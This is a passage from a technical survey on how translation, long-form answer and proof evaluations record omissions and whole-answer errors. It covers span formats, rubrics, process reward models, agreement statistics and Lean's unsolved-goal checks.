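| Quality score | Predicted spans and their severities | None; the score stays at 100 |
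| Error-free label | "No errors" means error-free; one or more spans means errors | Unclear, since the omission is an error but has no span |

The organisers' software could still add a penalty for the field before calculating the score. In the tablet example, the score would be 80 if the omission counted like any other major error and 90 if it didn't. The 2025 scorer is a precedent for ignoring it.

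The difference would matter most for the quality score, because annotators assign the human scores used for comparison directly rather than by formula. In the companion task on predicting scores, WMT (2026) has annotators mark errors and then give a score from 0 to 100, with three translations of the same text on screen. Seeing the translations together may help annotators notice omissions, since a phrase missing from one is often present in another. An annotator who notices an omission can lower the score a lot, but if the conversion ignores the field, a system that found the same omission would still be recorded as predicting 100. Participants can avoid this by submitting their own scores to the companion task.

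Under the literal reading, an empty translation could receive a perfect score even though it omits the entire source text. It has no characters, so it contains no valid span, and the system can report the error only in the omission field. If that field does not count, the error does not affect the score. WMT presumably handles empty translations separately, but the same problem arises, less obviously, when a translation stops after its first sentence.

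The human annotations for 2026 are of limited help in studying omissions. According to *In the Blind* (2026), WMT's release contains 561,481 error spans, but the category field is empty for all of them, so it can't be used to count the spans that concern missing text.

A scorer could also match errors by meaning. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tried this as an exploratory check, using GPT-5.4 to pair annotations that describe the same error even when their boundaries differ. This kind of matching could credit two annotators who noticed the same omission but marked it in different places.

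### Translations that are wrong throughout

Adding up penalties works badly when the whole translation is wrong, because a single span over everything counts as a single mistake. After a pilot, Freitag and colleagues added a category called "Non-translation" for text so garbled, or so unrelated to the source, that listing separate errors would be pointless. It covers the whole segment, excludes all other marks and carries a penalty of 25 points, the same as five major errors. The 2024 guidelines mentioned above have a similar category, "Unintelligible", which annotators should use only if no smaller span would do.

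Under a comparable WMT rule for 2026, a translation with a single major error spanning the entire segment scores 0, instead of the 90 that ordinary subtraction would give. Taken literally, the rule no longer applies if a system marks everything except the final full stop, and the score returns to 90.

MPP removes the distortion that a whole-answer span causes in character-based scores. Imagine a test set with ten major errors: nine of 10 characters each and one completely wrong segment of 200 characters. A system marks the nine short errors exactly and misses the long one. Its recall is 90 ÷ 290, or 31%, by characters and 9 ÷ 10, or 90%, under MPP. Perrella and colleagues prefer the second figure because human annotators assign severity to an error regardless of its length. However, MPP also gives a completely wrong segment no more weight than one seriously wrong word.

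Errors spread across several places fit the span format less well. The MQM catalogue gives the example of a vehicle manual that calls one part a "brake release lever", a "brake disengagement lever" and two other names. None of these names is necessarily wrong, but using all four for the same part is an error. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a competition entry that looks for such inconsistencies. When an inconsistency has no single position because it involves several separate places, the system leaves it out of its list of spans, though it apparently still counts in the quality score. The format causes this loss, and a small change, allowing several spans per error, would prevent it. The MQM prompt that Almaghout and colleagues used gives each error a list of spans, which can lie in the source or the translation, so a model can report all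 four names as one error.

A different failure occurred with translations from English into Egyptian Arabic at WMT 2025. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that about 60% of them were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. This is a clear case of a wrong approach, because the sentences were accurate and fluent, and changing a few words would not have fixed them. Annotators had instructions to mark the whole of any such translation and score it 0, and they did so almost unanimously. The four models had the same instruction in their prompts but gave high scores.

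Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was above 0.9 between people and negative between models and people. The format allowed this flaw to be recorded and the prompt described it, so the poor agreement was due to the models' weakness as critics. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. All are weaker than the current best models, and newer ones may do better.

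### How far annotators agree about omissions

Almaghout and colleagues also measured agreement for each type of error, which gives a rare direct comparison between omissions and other flaws. They used MQM annotations from WMT 2023, their own MQM annotations of long web texts in 70 language pairs, and ESA annotations from WMT 2025. The figures are F1 scores from 0 to 1. For "any error", two marks matched if they shared at least one character. For a named MQM category, the annotators also had to choose the same category.

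| Data | Type of mark | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023 (MQM) | Any error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| | Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| | Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Long web texts (MQM) | Any error | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
| | Mistranslation | 0.29 | 0.12–0.30 |
| | Omission | 0.24 | 0.02–0.20 |
| WMT 2025 (ESA) | Any error | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| | Missing text | 0.20 | 0.07–0.15 |

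On the WMT 2023 data, people agreed most about mistranslations, with omissions a close second. So omissions are not unusually hard for people to agree on when there is a source text to mark. The models came close to human agreement on mistranslations but fell well short on omissions. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, matched the human figure of 0.37 for mistranslations but reached only 0.14 for omissions.

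The models could mark the source text, so having nowhere to mark an omission does not explain the gap. Omissions were rarer than mistranslations, and the models did poorly on most of the rarer categories. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in two of the models and set it low in a third, which may have hurt performance on a task that requires comparing two texts.

The ESA figure of 0.20 is low, given that two annotators who both mark missing text cannot disagree about its position. The ESA format may not be the cause, because that data covers other languages, including Maasai, on which annotators barely agreed at all.

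Much of the disagreement probably comes from people overlooking errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA annotations with those from a more thorough process called RATE. The RATE annotators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors found with RATE. Even when Kocmi and colleagues had the same people repeat their MQM annotations after two months, only 29% of the errors overlapped. A critic that correctly reports an omission the reference annotator overlooked therefore loses precision.

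Removing the spans does not solve the problem either. KIWI-XXL is an automatic evaluator that gives a translation one overall score and marks no spans. *M^2PO* (2025) reports that KIWI-XXL's performance dropped by 11.6 points when the test included partial omissions, and anchoring can't have caused that drop. XCOMET, which can also mark spans, dropped by 10.8 points. The paper attributes the drops to the evaluators' failure to penalise translations that are fluent but incomplete.

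### Finding an omission by deleting the source

Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, found a way to detect omissions that does not rely on a critic noticing them. They used an ordinary translation model, which can calculate how probable any given translation is for any given source. If a translation has left out a phrase, it should look like a better translation of a source that never contained the phrase. The method works as follows:

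1. A program analyses the grammar of the source and divides it into phrases.
2. It deletes one phrase, which leaves a shorter source.
3. The translation model calculates the probability of the existing translation twice, given the full source and given the shorter one.
4. If the translation is more probable given the shorter source, the program marks the deleted phrase as omitted.

If X is the source, Y the translation and X′ the source without the phrase, the test is whether P(Y | X′) > P(Y | X). The calculation for the tablet sentence might look like the one below, which uses invented numbers. Each number is the average log probability per word, so values closer to zero mean a more probable translation.

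| Source given to the model | Score of "Take three tablets in the morning." | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | −1.2 | |
| Without "nach dem Essen" (after eating) | −0.9 | Omitted |
| Without "morgens" (in the morning) | −2.1 | Translated |

The wrong number makes little difference, because "three" is an unlikely translation of "zwei" in every row. To find additions, the program instead deletes phrases from the translation and uses a model that translates in the opposite direction.

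The method marks the omission in the source text, where an MQM annotator would mark it. It needs no reference translation and no training examples of omissions, and Vamvas and Sennrich found it about as accurate as a system trained specifically for the task. However, it doesn't distinguish important omissions from unimportant ones, so it may also mark a word that a good translator left out because it would be redundant in the target language.

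The same test could apply to a chat model's answer, with the user's request in place of the source. Deleting "stop if a row is malformed" from the request for the payments function should make the faulty program more probable, because the program does not carry out that instruction. The signal might be weak, since an answer follows its request much more loosely than a translation follows its source. The test would also miss the mistake of grouping customers by name, because the request does not include the fact that two customers can share a name.

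## Long-form answers: labels for the whole answer beside marked spans

A question gives much less guidance about what to include than a translator's source text does. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts to review answers to questions from Reddit. One question was about the pros and cons of buying a house with a mortgage or with cash. GPT-4's eight-sentence answer covered the advantages of each and why someone with enough cash might still borrow. The expert objected that the answer left out the disadvantages. A mortgage brings interest and fees and puts the home at risk, and paying cash leaves less money for other investments. Because the objection is to missing content, none of the eight sentences is the obvious one to mark.

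Researchers have recorded omissions and whole-answer errors with a score for the whole answer, a mark on some existing text, or a checklist written before anyone reads the answer.

### A separate reward for completeness

Ordinary RLHF gives each answer a single score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) replaced it with a separate score for each kind of error. The paper's models are long outdated, but its method clearly shows what happens to a penalty that isn't tied to a specific place in the answer.

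The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from a few Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans with incorrect or unverifiable facts. They could report missing information only for the whole answer, and when they did, they also listed the passage sentences that contained it. They found missing information in 75% of the answers.

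Two workers labelled the same 300 answers and agreed 85% of the time on whether anything was missing. If each worker independently called 75% of answers incomplete, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, so 85% is about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Workers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of spans, which suggests that they can label an answer as incomplete fairly reliably if they don't have to mark where something is missing.

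Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each kind of error and combined them. The reward for token t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log( P_θ(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t) )

- x is the question with its passages, and y is the answer.
- k is the kind of error, and j numbers the segments that the reward model scores. The segments are parts of sentences for irrelevance, sentences for facts and the whole answer for missing information.
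- T_jk is the last token of a segment. The term 1(t = T_jk) equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so a reward arrives only when a segment ends.
- R_k is the reward model's score and w_k its weight. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.
- The last term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. It compares how probable the new and original models find the token a_t after the text so far, s_t, and β sets the size of the penalty.

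The table applies this to the mortgage answer. It treats every sentence as one segment for both relevance and facts, and it ignores the drift penalty. The relevance and fact models give +1 or −1. The completeness model can give any number, and its score of −1 in the table is invented.

| Where the reward arrives | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of each of sentences 1–7 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | None | 0.8 |
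| End of sentence 8 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.3 × (−1) | 0.5 |
| End of sentence 4, if it made a false claim | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × (−1) | None | −0.2 |

The penalty for a false claim comes at the end of the sentence containing it, but the penalty for the missing disadvantages comes at the end of sentence 8, which is about keeping cash in reserve and has nothing wrong with it. The workers had recorded in detail what was missing, but the completeness model reduces that to a single number, so the penalty doesn't show what the answer left out.

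The training algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier tokens, but the effect fades by at least 5% per token in the settings Wu and colleagues used. A token 50 places before the end therefore receives at most 8% of the final penalty directly. A second model, which predicts future reward as the answer is generated, can partly compensate for this. If it learns to predict a low score once an answer moves on from mortgages without mentioning their costs, the training signal will appear near that point.

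Another experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how much it helps to locate errors. The researchers trained a model to avoid toxic language, using the same toxicity scorer either after every sentence or once at the end. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity of the worst of four outputs averaged 0.081 with sentence-level rewards and 0.130 with a single reward, compared with 0.192 before training. But toxic words have a definite place in the text, whereas researchers would have to decide where each omission is before they could run the same comparison for omissions.

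The completeness reward had an effect even though it doesn't point to a location in the answer. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the average completeness score, as measured by the reward model itself, fell from 0.27 to 0.12. In human comparisons on 200 questions, the full method gave the more complete answer 19.5% of the time and ordinary RLHF 9.5%; the rest were ties. The two methods differed in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the completeness reward.

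The relevance reward affected completeness even more. Without it, the completeness score rose to 0.74 and the answers became about three quarters longer, because the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. A model can most easily avoid omissions by including everything, so a completeness score for the whole answer needs to be paired with a reward that discourages irrelevant text.

### HaluQuestQA: marking text when something is absent

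The mortgage question comes from HaluQuestQA, a dataset Sachdeva and colleagues built from 698 Reddit questions in seven subjects. Each question has a popular answer from Reddit and one from GPT-4. Experts marked five kinds of problem: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, incomplete information, and unhelpful references or examples.

For incomplete information, the instructions let experts either highlight text that lacked detail or select the label "Answer 1" or "Answer 2" if the answer lacked something relevant. Either way, they had to write down what was missing. In the example from the instructions, an answer says that alcohol breaks down a barrier between the stomach and the throat, and the reviewer wants to know what the barrier is. A highlight works well there because the complaint is about a particular phrase. The expert marked the entire answer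 for the mortgage complaint, which is not about a particular phrase.

Sachdeva and colleagues report agreement only on which answer the experts preferred. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. It is therefore unknown whether two experts would notice the same omission or attach it to the same sentence.

The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to label each sentence of an answer as complete or incomplete and give reasons. Where an expert had marked a whole answer, they copied the label and the reason to all its sentences. All eight sentences of the mortgage answer were therefore labeled incomplete. This trained the model to label a sentence about the negotiating power of cash buyers incomplete because the answer doesn't mention mortgage fees.

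In another training example, an answer about copyright and trademarks says, "A copyright protects content." The expert marked this sentence as incomplete, saying the answer failed to mention works other than music and lyrics. But three sentences later, the answer says that copyright can also cover an image and gives an album cover as an example. Whether something is missing depends on the whole answer, so a critic who concentrates on one sentence can easily get it wrong.

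On a test set of about 50 answers, the trained model marked exactly the right sentences 37% of the time, compared with 24% without the training. The trained model marked a neighbouring sentence another 24% of the time and something else in the remaining 39% of cases. These scores may understate what it learned, because they ignore the reasons it gave, which can be correct even when the mark is counted as wrong. For about 20% of the test answers, the feedback included invented web references. Generating 20 versions of the feedback and keeping the most consistent one reduced this to about 10%.

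### What the 84% preference means

Next, Sachdeva and colleagues gave the feedback to a second model, which rewrote the answers. Its prompt contained the reasons but not the sentences they were attached to, so any improvement came from the reasons alone.

Three annotators compared the rewritten answers with the originals for about 50 questions from each of three datasets. They preferred the rewritten answers 92% of the time on HaluQuestQA, 60% on ASQA (the source of the questions that Wu and colleagues used) and 100% on ELI5, an older set of Reddit questions, for an average of 84%.

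That is good evidence that people like the rewritten answers better than the originals. It doesn't show that the specific feedback was responsible, because the annotators never saw answers rewritten without it. The researchers did make that comparison with an automatic evaluator, which gave these shares of answers with errors:

| Answers | HaluQuestQA | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 34.8% | 22.9% |
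| Rewritten after a prompt that only asked for an improvement | 1.3% | 20.9% | 10.1% |
| Rewritten after a prompt that also said the answer was incomplete | 1.3% | 18.7% | 6.1% |
| Rewritten with the feedback model's reasons | 0.7% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Rewritten with the experts' reasons | 2.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

Most of the improvement came from just asking the model to improve its answer. Telling it that the answer was incomplete, without saying how, lowered the share of answers with errors by a further two points on ASQA and four on ELI5. Giving it the specific reasons lowered the share by about two more points on each. On HaluQuestQA, the differences between the rewritten versions amount to about one answer. The reasons helped more with a newer model, Llama 3, on ASQA, where they cut the share of answers with errors from 20.9% to 10.2%.

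The 60% on ASQA is also weak evidence by itself, because annotators called 82% of those pairs equally comprehensive and their agreement on which answer was better was close to chance.

Filling gaps can introduce errors too. One answer listed cities on the Danube, and the feedback asked which countries they were in. The rewritten answer sorted the cities by country but added Bucharest, Chișinău and Odesa, none of which is on the Danube.

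### Rubrics: deciding beforehand what an answer needs

A rubric is a list of requirements, usually weighted, that a grader checks one at a time. Many items are **presence checks**, closed questions about whether the answer includes one named fact or meets one named requirement. A grader who reads "Does the answer give a disadvantage of a mortgage?" does not have to notice an omission unprompted or mark any text. Researchers check AI-written clinical notes in a similar way, one fact at a time.

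Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, used rubrics to measure completeness on 1,813 everyday questions about photographs. Their benchmark, GAMUT, can handle lists from which an answer needs several items but no particular one. A GAMUT-style item for the mortgage question might be:

> Mentions at least two of the following disadvantages of a mortgage: interest, fees, the risk of losing the home.

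A language model judges whether the answer meets the item, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of items with each verdict, in that order, the score for a group of items is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C).

If the mortgage rubric has four essential items, and GPT-4's answer meets three and misses the one above, its score for the group is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If the answer had instead said that mortgages carry no costs or risks, the score would be (3 − 2) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.2. Essential items normally carry 60% of the total weight, so the omission lowers the overall score by 0.15 and the false statement lowers it by 0.48. A lenient judge might give half credit for the missed item, because the answer says cash buyers pay no interest.

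Omissions were the most common failure for all 14 models in the study. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29% of rubric items and contradicted 4%. The weakest missed 68% and contradicted 8%. Newer models may miss less. The method makes omissions look more common relative to false statements, because it counts a false statement only if it contradicts something in the rubric.

Chen and colleagues tested whether model judges agreed with each other, and two of the judges ranked all 14 models in the same order. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides evidence on agreement with experts. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for misleading or inaccurate content. An answer that leaves out required content earns no points for it, but those points still count toward the maximum possible score.

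*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used these rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries, repeated HealthBench's check of its automatic grader on 3,000 examples. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.707, and physicians agreed with each other at 0.681. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Random guessing that matched the overall share of "met" verdicts would score about 0.5.

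So the model did as well as another physician would, but physicians often disagree even when the requirement is in writing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that studies of this kind must report agreement corrected for chance, and the HealthBench figures support this. The figures combine all types of criteria, so agreement on omissions alone could be higher or lower.

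### The requirement that nobody wrote down

A rubric misses whatever its author forgot to include. If the author of the mortgage rubric didn't think of the risk of losing the home, an answer that leaves it out can get full marks.

Reviewing a rubric item by item can overlook missing criteria, just as checking an answer sentence by sentence can overlook what it leaves out. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deleted half the criteria from each of 60 expert-written rubrics. A language model simulating a panel of experts still rated the remaining criteria about as essential as before.

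Longer rubrics help up to a point. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, short rubrics failed to cover the core of a case and long ones spread the score over minor details, so the benchmark uses 30 criteria per case. A rubric can also include a catch-all item, such as "No unsafe omission" in *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health. Such an item can cover omissions the rubric's writer did not foresee, but the grader has to find them without help.

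The best reply to the objection comes from Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, who use the rubric itself to look for what it lacks:

1. A language model writes an answer that tries to satisfy every item in the rubric.
2. A separate model sees only the question and this answer, and lists important information that is still missing.
3. Another model turns the relevant omissions into new items, unless the rubric already covers them.

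For the mortgage question, the answer might mention interest and fees because the rubric requires them. The reviewer could then point out that it doesn't mention losing the home. This is easier than reviewing an ordinary answer, because an answer that already meets the known requirements leaves fewer other omissions to report. The check is also needed only once per question and helps with every later answer.

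The complete method's scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's did, but the method includes several other steps, so the result does not show how much this one contributed. Because expert rubrics are the standard, the comparison also can't be used to detect a requirement that the experts also missed. Models leave things out of answer keys too, and the reviewer is a language model that may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the rubric. The reply is still a good one, because developers can search repeatedly for missing requirements instead of having to foresee them all at once.

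### Which method can express a wrong approach?

Rubrics can address these flaws most directly. The instructions for HaluQuestQA include a question that asks why humans need balanced nutrition when animals do not. Animals do need it, so an answer that explains why they manage without it takes the wrong approach, even if each sentence is accurate. A rubric can require that the answer correct the false assumption. For the payments function, a rubric item could require that two customers with the same name get separate totals.

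Fine-Grained RLHF has no category for a bad plan. Its relevance and fact models score the answer piece by piece, and its completeness model compares how much information answers contain. A general preference score could penalise a bad plan, but the preference model that Wu and colleagues trained for comparison predicted the human choice in only 57% of pairs. The completeness model reached 71% on its own task.

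HaluQuestQA comes closer, because experts mark the false assumption in the question and note whether the answers correct it. This amounts to a source-side mark for a wrong approach, and it is useful because about 40% of the technology and economics questions rested on misinformation. But it covers only wrong approaches that start from a false assumption. An expert would have to describe any other kind in the written explanation of which answer was better.

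A rubric author who has one solution in mind may write an item that fails a different but valid approach, a fault that Aich and colleagues call rigidity. The item about customers with the same name avoids this because it specifies the result and not the method.

The other weakness is the weighting. Aich and colleagues calculated how much of the total score an answer could keep if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. The highest figure for each rubric averaged 95% across rubrics. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare weights with importance, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. A simulated panel decided which criteria were essential, so the exact figures call for some caution. But a program that merges different customers' payments should not score 95% because it reads the file correctly and skips refunds. One remedy is to cap the total score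 of any answer that fails the item about the overall approach.

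## Mathematical solutions: missing steps and wrong approaches

Language models usually write mathematical solutions as a series of short steps, so researchers attach criticism to a step instead of a phrase or a line. They usually label a solution with the number of its first wrong step, which works well for arithmetic slips. But a proof can fail even though every step is true, because it skips a case or proves something other than what the problem asked for, and such a proof has no wrong step to label.

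### The first-wrong-step rule

The rule became common with a dataset called PRM800K. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to label the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. A negative label meant that the step was incorrect or unreasonable, and the researchers used no labels after the first wrong step. With these labels they trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability p that each step is correct. The score for a solution with n steps is the product

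score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Lightman and colleagues argued that, without a final answer to check, judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake. This is true only if every flaw counts as a mistake in some step. The assumption did little harm in PRM800K, because its problems have answers that a program can check. A solution that overlooks a case will often end with the wrong answer, which makes its last step wrong.

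*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned the rule into a test with 3,400 solutions. Each solution's label is the number of its earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if all the steps are correct. The paper's list of errors includes "completeness errors", such as a missing condition or justification that affects the solution's validity. Annotators could therefore record an omission, but only by marking a step as wrong.

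Sometimes the annotators found no wrong step in a solution whose final answer was wrong. The researchers discarded these solutions, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from Olympiad-level problems. Some were probably annotated incorrectly. But an overlooked case or a misread question could also produce a wrong answer without a wrong step, so the researchers may have discarded some of the clearest examples of these flaws.

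*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this convention. A model looks for the first step at which its estimate that the reasoning is valid drops below 0.5. If it finds none, it predicts that the whole solution is correct.

### A proof with a missing case

Suppose the problem is to show that the square of every whole number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. A model answers:

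```text
Step 0. If n = 3k, then n² = 3(3k²), so the remainder is 0.
Step 1. If n = 3k + 2, then n² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, so the remainder is 1.
Step 2. Therefore n² leaves remainder 0 or 1 for every whole number n.
```

The proof never considers n = 3k + 1. That case is easy, since n² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1, and the conclusion is true. A critic who only checks whether each statement is true will return −1, the label for a flawless proof. There are several other ways to treat the gap:

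| Rule | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Label the first false statement | −1 | The gap leaves no trace |
| Blame the step after the gap | 1 | Correct algebra looks wrong, and reordering the cases changes the label |
| Blame the conclusion | 2 | The label doesn't show which case is missing |
| Grade the whole proof | "Incomplete", or a few points off | The grade has no location |

Marking the conclusion as the error is the most defensible way to label the steps. The reasoning fails at step 2, because two cases cannot support a claim about every whole number. But this rule cannot be applied if the proof stops before it reaches a conclusion.

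The product score has a related weakness, which is that it can rank a complete proof below an incomplete one. If a reward model gives each of the three steps a probability of 0.98, the proof scores 0.98³, or about 0.94. Adding the missing case as a fourth step, also at 0.98, lowers the score to about 0.92. A reward model that had learned to give step 2 a low probability, such as 0.3, would avoid this, because the incomplete proof would then score about 0.29. The omission can affect the score only by lowering the probability the model gives to an existing step.

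### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Now suppose the problem is to prove that if n² is even, then n is even. The model answers:

```text
Step 0. Suppose n is even, so n = 2k for some whole number k.
Step 1. Then n² = 4k² = 2(2k²).
Step 2. So n² is even.
```

Every step is valid, but this proves the converse, that if n is even then n² is even. The first-wrong-step label is again −1. A critic could blame step 0 for supposing that n is even, which is what the proof should conclude, but that supposition is not an error in itself. Step 2 is not an error either, because it is true and follows from the steps before it. Changing a single step would not repair the proof, which needs a different argument, such as showing that every odd n has an odd square.

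Some newer classifications include this flaw. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) has separate classes for missing edge cases, omitting or contradicting the given constraints, and reasoning about an irrelevant or narrower problem. One proof can have several of these errors.

### How FindTheFlaws records errors

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five datasets in *FindTheFlaws* for testing whether critics can identify the actual flaw in a solution as well as reject the solution. The datasets record flaws in different ways, which affects what we can learn from them about omissions.

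| Dataset | How it records a flaw | Could it record the missing case above? |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | Number of the wrong step, with an explanation | Only by blaming a step |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | Number of the first wrong step | Only by blaming a step |
| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | A judgement on each sentence, with comments | Only beside a sentence |
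| Python650 (arguments about whether a program is correct) | Quoted passages with comments | Probably only with a stand-in span |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | A written evaluation | Yes |

For GPQA Diamond Plus, the researchers asked experts to write flawed solutions with an unambiguous first error that other experts would agree on. This makes critics easier to score, but it favours flaws with an obvious location, like the bugs inserted into CriticGPT's training data.

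Even these errors were not always easy to locate. In a later version of the work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the one given by the solution's author 78.5% of the time on GPQA Diamond Plus and 90.5% on Modified TheoremQA. Some mismatches were presumably o3's mistakes, but because o3 had the correct solution, many may reflect ambiguity about which error comes first.

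People disagree too. In CELS, the researchers labelled a sentence ambiguous if only one reviewer objected to it, and about 18% of the sentences fell into this group. In ProcessBench, the first three annotators all agreed on 80% of the flawless solutions to the hardest set of problems, but on only 48% of the flawed ones. These figures exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded because too few annotators agreed.

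Flaws also seem harder to find when the conclusion is true. Python650 includes arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong with these arguments 40% of the time, compared with 77% for arguments that reached the wrong verdict. Human experts did so 26% and 60% of the time, respectively. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts often disagreed about the arguments with the right verdict, so some of the flaws in them may have been debatable. The proof with the missing case also has a true conclusion, so its conclusion would not make a reader suspicious.

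Asking critics for a correction helps when a flaw is hard to locate. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) found that critics sometimes picked the right step without understanding the mistake, so it also required them to produce a valid solution. A critic of the proof by cases would then have to supply the missing case, n = 3k + 1, whichever step it blamed.

### Tests with missing conditions

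*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few direct comparisons between missing conditions and other errors. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to introduce particular kinds of flaw. In 756 of the 6,216 items, the solution lacks a necessary premise, assumption or condition. The scores below combine performance on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing would score 50.

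| Who judged the steps | Missing conditions | False or contradictory steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.6 | 84.3 | 2.7 |
| Proprietary language models | 61.6 | 70.5 | 8.9 |
| Open language models | 51.2 | 58.6 | 7.4 |
| Process reward models | 54.4 | 60.0 | 5.6 |

Missing conditions were harder for every group, and the models' scores fell further on them than people's did. The human figures come from three volunteers and 50 items per category, so a difference of 2.7 points could be chance. The benchmark also attaches each missing condition to the steps it invalidates, about 2.5 per item. It therefore tests whether a critic can recognise a step that lacks support, but not whether the critic can report an omission that invalidates no particular step.

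The models in that table are old. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses PRMBench to test four newer commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each found the first error in only 47% to 49% of the items. But about a quarter of the items contain redundant or circular steps, which a critic looking for incorrect steps could reasonably accept. The paper also doesn't report results for missing conditions separately.

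### Grading the whole proof

Competition judges grade a proof as a whole, often from 0 to 7, so they don't have to mark where a flaw is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task with 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 United States Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct solutions and planted errors that would lose particular points in the marking scheme.

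They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76, giving the same grade 58% of the time and coming within one point 85% of the time. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution. Without those materials, the best result was 0.53.

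The models also tended to give too many points. In a closer comparison of four models that had the marking scheme and a standard prompt, three gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average, and the fourth gave 0.7 too few. Overlooking gaps would raise grades, but so would overlooking false statements, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

A marking scheme works much like a rubric. *QED-Nano* (2026) instructs the grading model to check whether each step of the scheme occurs in the proof and whether the argument is rigorous enough, and usually to deduct only one or two points for overlooking a case that is easy to settle. On a seven-point scale, the proof with the missing case would therefore get 5 or 6, while the proof of the converse would presumably get 0. The first proof needs an extra line and the second needs a new argument, but the first-wrong-step rule could give both −1.

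Ospanov and colleagues say that writing a good marking scheme without a reference solution is still an open problem, which rules out grading with marking schemes for most new theorems. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) uses a simpler check that needs no scheme, in which GPT-5.4 judges whether the proof explains every step clearly and can return the verdict "incomplete". Like a catch-all rubric item, this check leaves the model to find omissions unaided.

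### What a proof assistant can find

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. One of the most widely used is Lean, which keeps a list of goals that the proof still has to establish. The theorem is the first goal. Splitting it into three cases replaces it with three goals, and Lean accepts the proof only when none remain. If the author lists just two cases, Lean demands a proof that they cover every whole number, and no such proof exists. If the author lists all three but forgets to prove one, Lean prints a message like this simplified version:

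```text
error: unsolved goals
h : n = 3 * k + 1
⊢ n ^ 2 % 3 = 0 ∨ n ^ 2 % 3 = 1
```

The second line gives the missing case. The last line says that the author still has to prove the remainder is 0 or 1. The step labels above don't include this information.

In Lean, an author can also postpone part of a proof by writing `sorry`, which works like an empty span. Lean accepts the placeholder, so anyone relying on it has to check for `sorry` separately. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found one in a supposedly correct proof in their training data. *MA-ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of theorems from mathematical analysis, classes proofs with placeholders or unproved goals as incomplete. Incomplete proofs were the most common failure for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder problems, with 80 cases.

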